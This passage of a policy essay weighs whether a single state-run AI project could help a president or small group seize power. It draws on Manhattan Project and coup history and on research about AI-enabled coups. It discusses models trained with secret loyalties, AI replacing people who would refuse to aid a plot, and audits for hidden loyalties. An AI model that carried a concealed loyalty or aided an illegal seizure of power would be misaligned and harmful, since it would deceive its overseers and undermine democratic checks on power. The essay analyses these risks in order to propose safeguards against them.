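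Security clearances would be a greater obstacle because many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, like the Anthropic staff whom the June directive locked out. Groves accepted refugees and a British team because he needed them, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union. An official running an AI project could exclude foreigners and lose much of the talent, or admit them and risk espionage as Groves did. Some engineers would also refuse to join a military programme, whatever their nationality.

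### Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

The most serious objection to a single project is that the people in charge could act without the rest of the government knowing. Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. After Stalin died in 1953, Beria's rivals arrested him and accused him, among other things, of approving preparations to test a hydrogen bomb without telling the rest of the leadership. They wanted to discredit him, so the charge may be exaggerated, but it was at least plausible in a system where one man controlled both the weapon and the flow of information about it.

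Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this worry to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the British research group Forethought. They identify three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems given secret loyalties during training, and exclusive access to the most capable models by a few people. Their argument about exclusive access has several steps, some with stronger evidence than others.

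History largely supports the claim that anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed to remove Mikhail Gorbachev partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. But coups often need fewer active supporters than this suggests. Naunihal Singh found in *Seizing Power* (2014) that plotters tend to win when they persuade the rest of the army that they have already won, because most officers want to avoid fighting one another. A small group can do that with a captured radio station. The need for wide cooperation protects established democracies much more than it protects weak states, because plotters in a democracy would also have to control courts, state governments and a press they do not own.

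Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could do the work of people who are reluctant to help. If a plot needs 30 people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot has about a 4 per cent chance of staying secret. Replacing 25 of them with software raises that chance to 59 per cent. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the improvement would be smaller.

AI can already do some of this work, such as reading intercepted messages, writing malicious code and planning operations. It cannot yet do what the KGB unit refused to do, because armies have few machines that can storm and hold a building. The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for drones in the same budget suggests that this limit may weaken, though most drones still need people to arm, launch and repair them. This step of the argument is therefore fairly convincing for surveillance and cyberattack, but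 it is still mostly a forecast where physical force is concerned.

The plotters would also need a model that nobody else could match. In 2026 no company held such a lead for long. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models in most of its classified work within months, which it could not have done if one company's models had been far ahead. Developers use their best models before the public can, but Anthropic shared even Mythos Preview with many outside partners. Davidson and his co-authors expect the gap to grow if AI systems take over AI research, because the leader's models would then improve themselves faster than a rival's. Nobody has demonstrated such a runaway lead. Plotters in a single state-run project would not need one, because the government would already have closed or absorbed its domestic competitors.

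Even with such a model, the group would have to overcome everyone else. Better planning would not protect it from armed force, and citizens can strike, judges can rule against it and soldiers can refuse to move. An outsider who tried to seize power with a model would face all of these obstacles. A sitting president would have a much easier task. He already commands the armed forces, but people may refuse his unlawful orders. A model that read officials' messages, identified the disloyal and did the work of those he dismissed would make refusal less of an obstacle. The argument is strongest in this case, and a project that answered only to the president would give him such a model.

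Finally, the plot must stay secret long enough to succeed. Compartments would help the plotters, since few people would see the whole system and each would have a legitimate reason not to ask questions. A model's secret loyalty might be harder to hide. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that auditors with the weights and training data would have a reasonable chance of finding one, though a conspirator's model might be more deceptive than the one in the experiment.

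Together, the steps show that a state-run project would weaken several of the things that have made coups difficult in democracies, but not that exclusive access would probably lead to a coup. Davidson and his co-authors note that the same argument applies to a company far ahead of its rivals. A state-run project would lower the risk from an ambitious chief executive but raise the risk from an ambitious head of government, who already has an army. In a separate paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

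### Safety features for such a project

People who expect a state-run project anyway have proposed ways to make it safer. Davidson and his co-authors would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, have independent experts check the models for secret loyalties, and share access among several institutions so that no group has capabilities that others lack. For example, Congress and the courts might use the project's model to examine the executive's conduct. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes borrowing from older safety systems, including urgent-warning channels like the one of 1959.

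Sharing access is the most useful of these ideas because the power-seizure argument depends on access being exclusive. Congressional staff with their own access to a model could test an official's claims about it, whereas Rockefeller had no way to test what officials told him in 2003. But sharing access would also give spies more places to steal information from, and legislators would have to learn to use the model well.

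Some proposals would go further and require keys from more than one branch of government to run the model at all. American law limits this. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that a single house of Congress could not overturn an executive decision on its own, and in 1986 it ruled that Congress could not give executive duties to an official it could remove. Giving a senator a key to a military model would probably violate those principles. Congress could instead forbid specified uses by law, withhold funding, or require a court's permission for surveillance of Americans, as it did in 1978 for wiretaps in intelligence cases.

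It could also create an independent board with power to order a halt. But Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, although the statute allowed removal only for cause, so a board's independence may last only as long as a president tolerates it. A requirement that Congress renew the project every two years would be harder to evade, because funding would stop if legislators did nothing.

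These protections would all be weaker after the project began, when its directors would have the best model and could classify evidence of any problem. If Congress wants them, it should therefore write them into the law that creates the project. The 1946 Act did this by creating the Joint Committee, but the United States had already used the bomb by then.

### China's arrangement

China is the rival that American supporters of a state-run project usually cite, and its government directs AI companies more closely than the American government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what content it may produce. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence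 work. Communist Party committees operate inside large private companies, and state bodies hold small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These "golden shares" carry special rights, such as a seat on the board.

The state also provides money. In March 2025, state-backed groups in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the company now called Z.ai, which published the GLM-5.2 weights. Officials can also informally restrict travel and purchases. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and in September the Financial Times reported that a regulator had told companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

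It is much less clear how much the armed forces control. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned defence firms were prominent, but many universities and younger private companies also won AI work. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The Pentagon has put Tencent and Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. Such a listing reflects an American judgement about a company's links to the armed forces and does not show that the army holds its best model weights.

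China is not known to have a single state-run AI project. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and others compete for customers, and several publish their weights, which a government that wanted exclusive custody would presumably forbid. In 2024 the US-China commission offered little evidence that Beijing was running its own Manhattan Project. China's leaders may prefer to let companies compete, since Chinese law and Party control would let them take over a laboratory quickly. They could also be running a secret programme alongside the companies. Foreign analysts can look for signs of one, such as large data centres and scientists who stop publishing, but both can also have commercial explanations.
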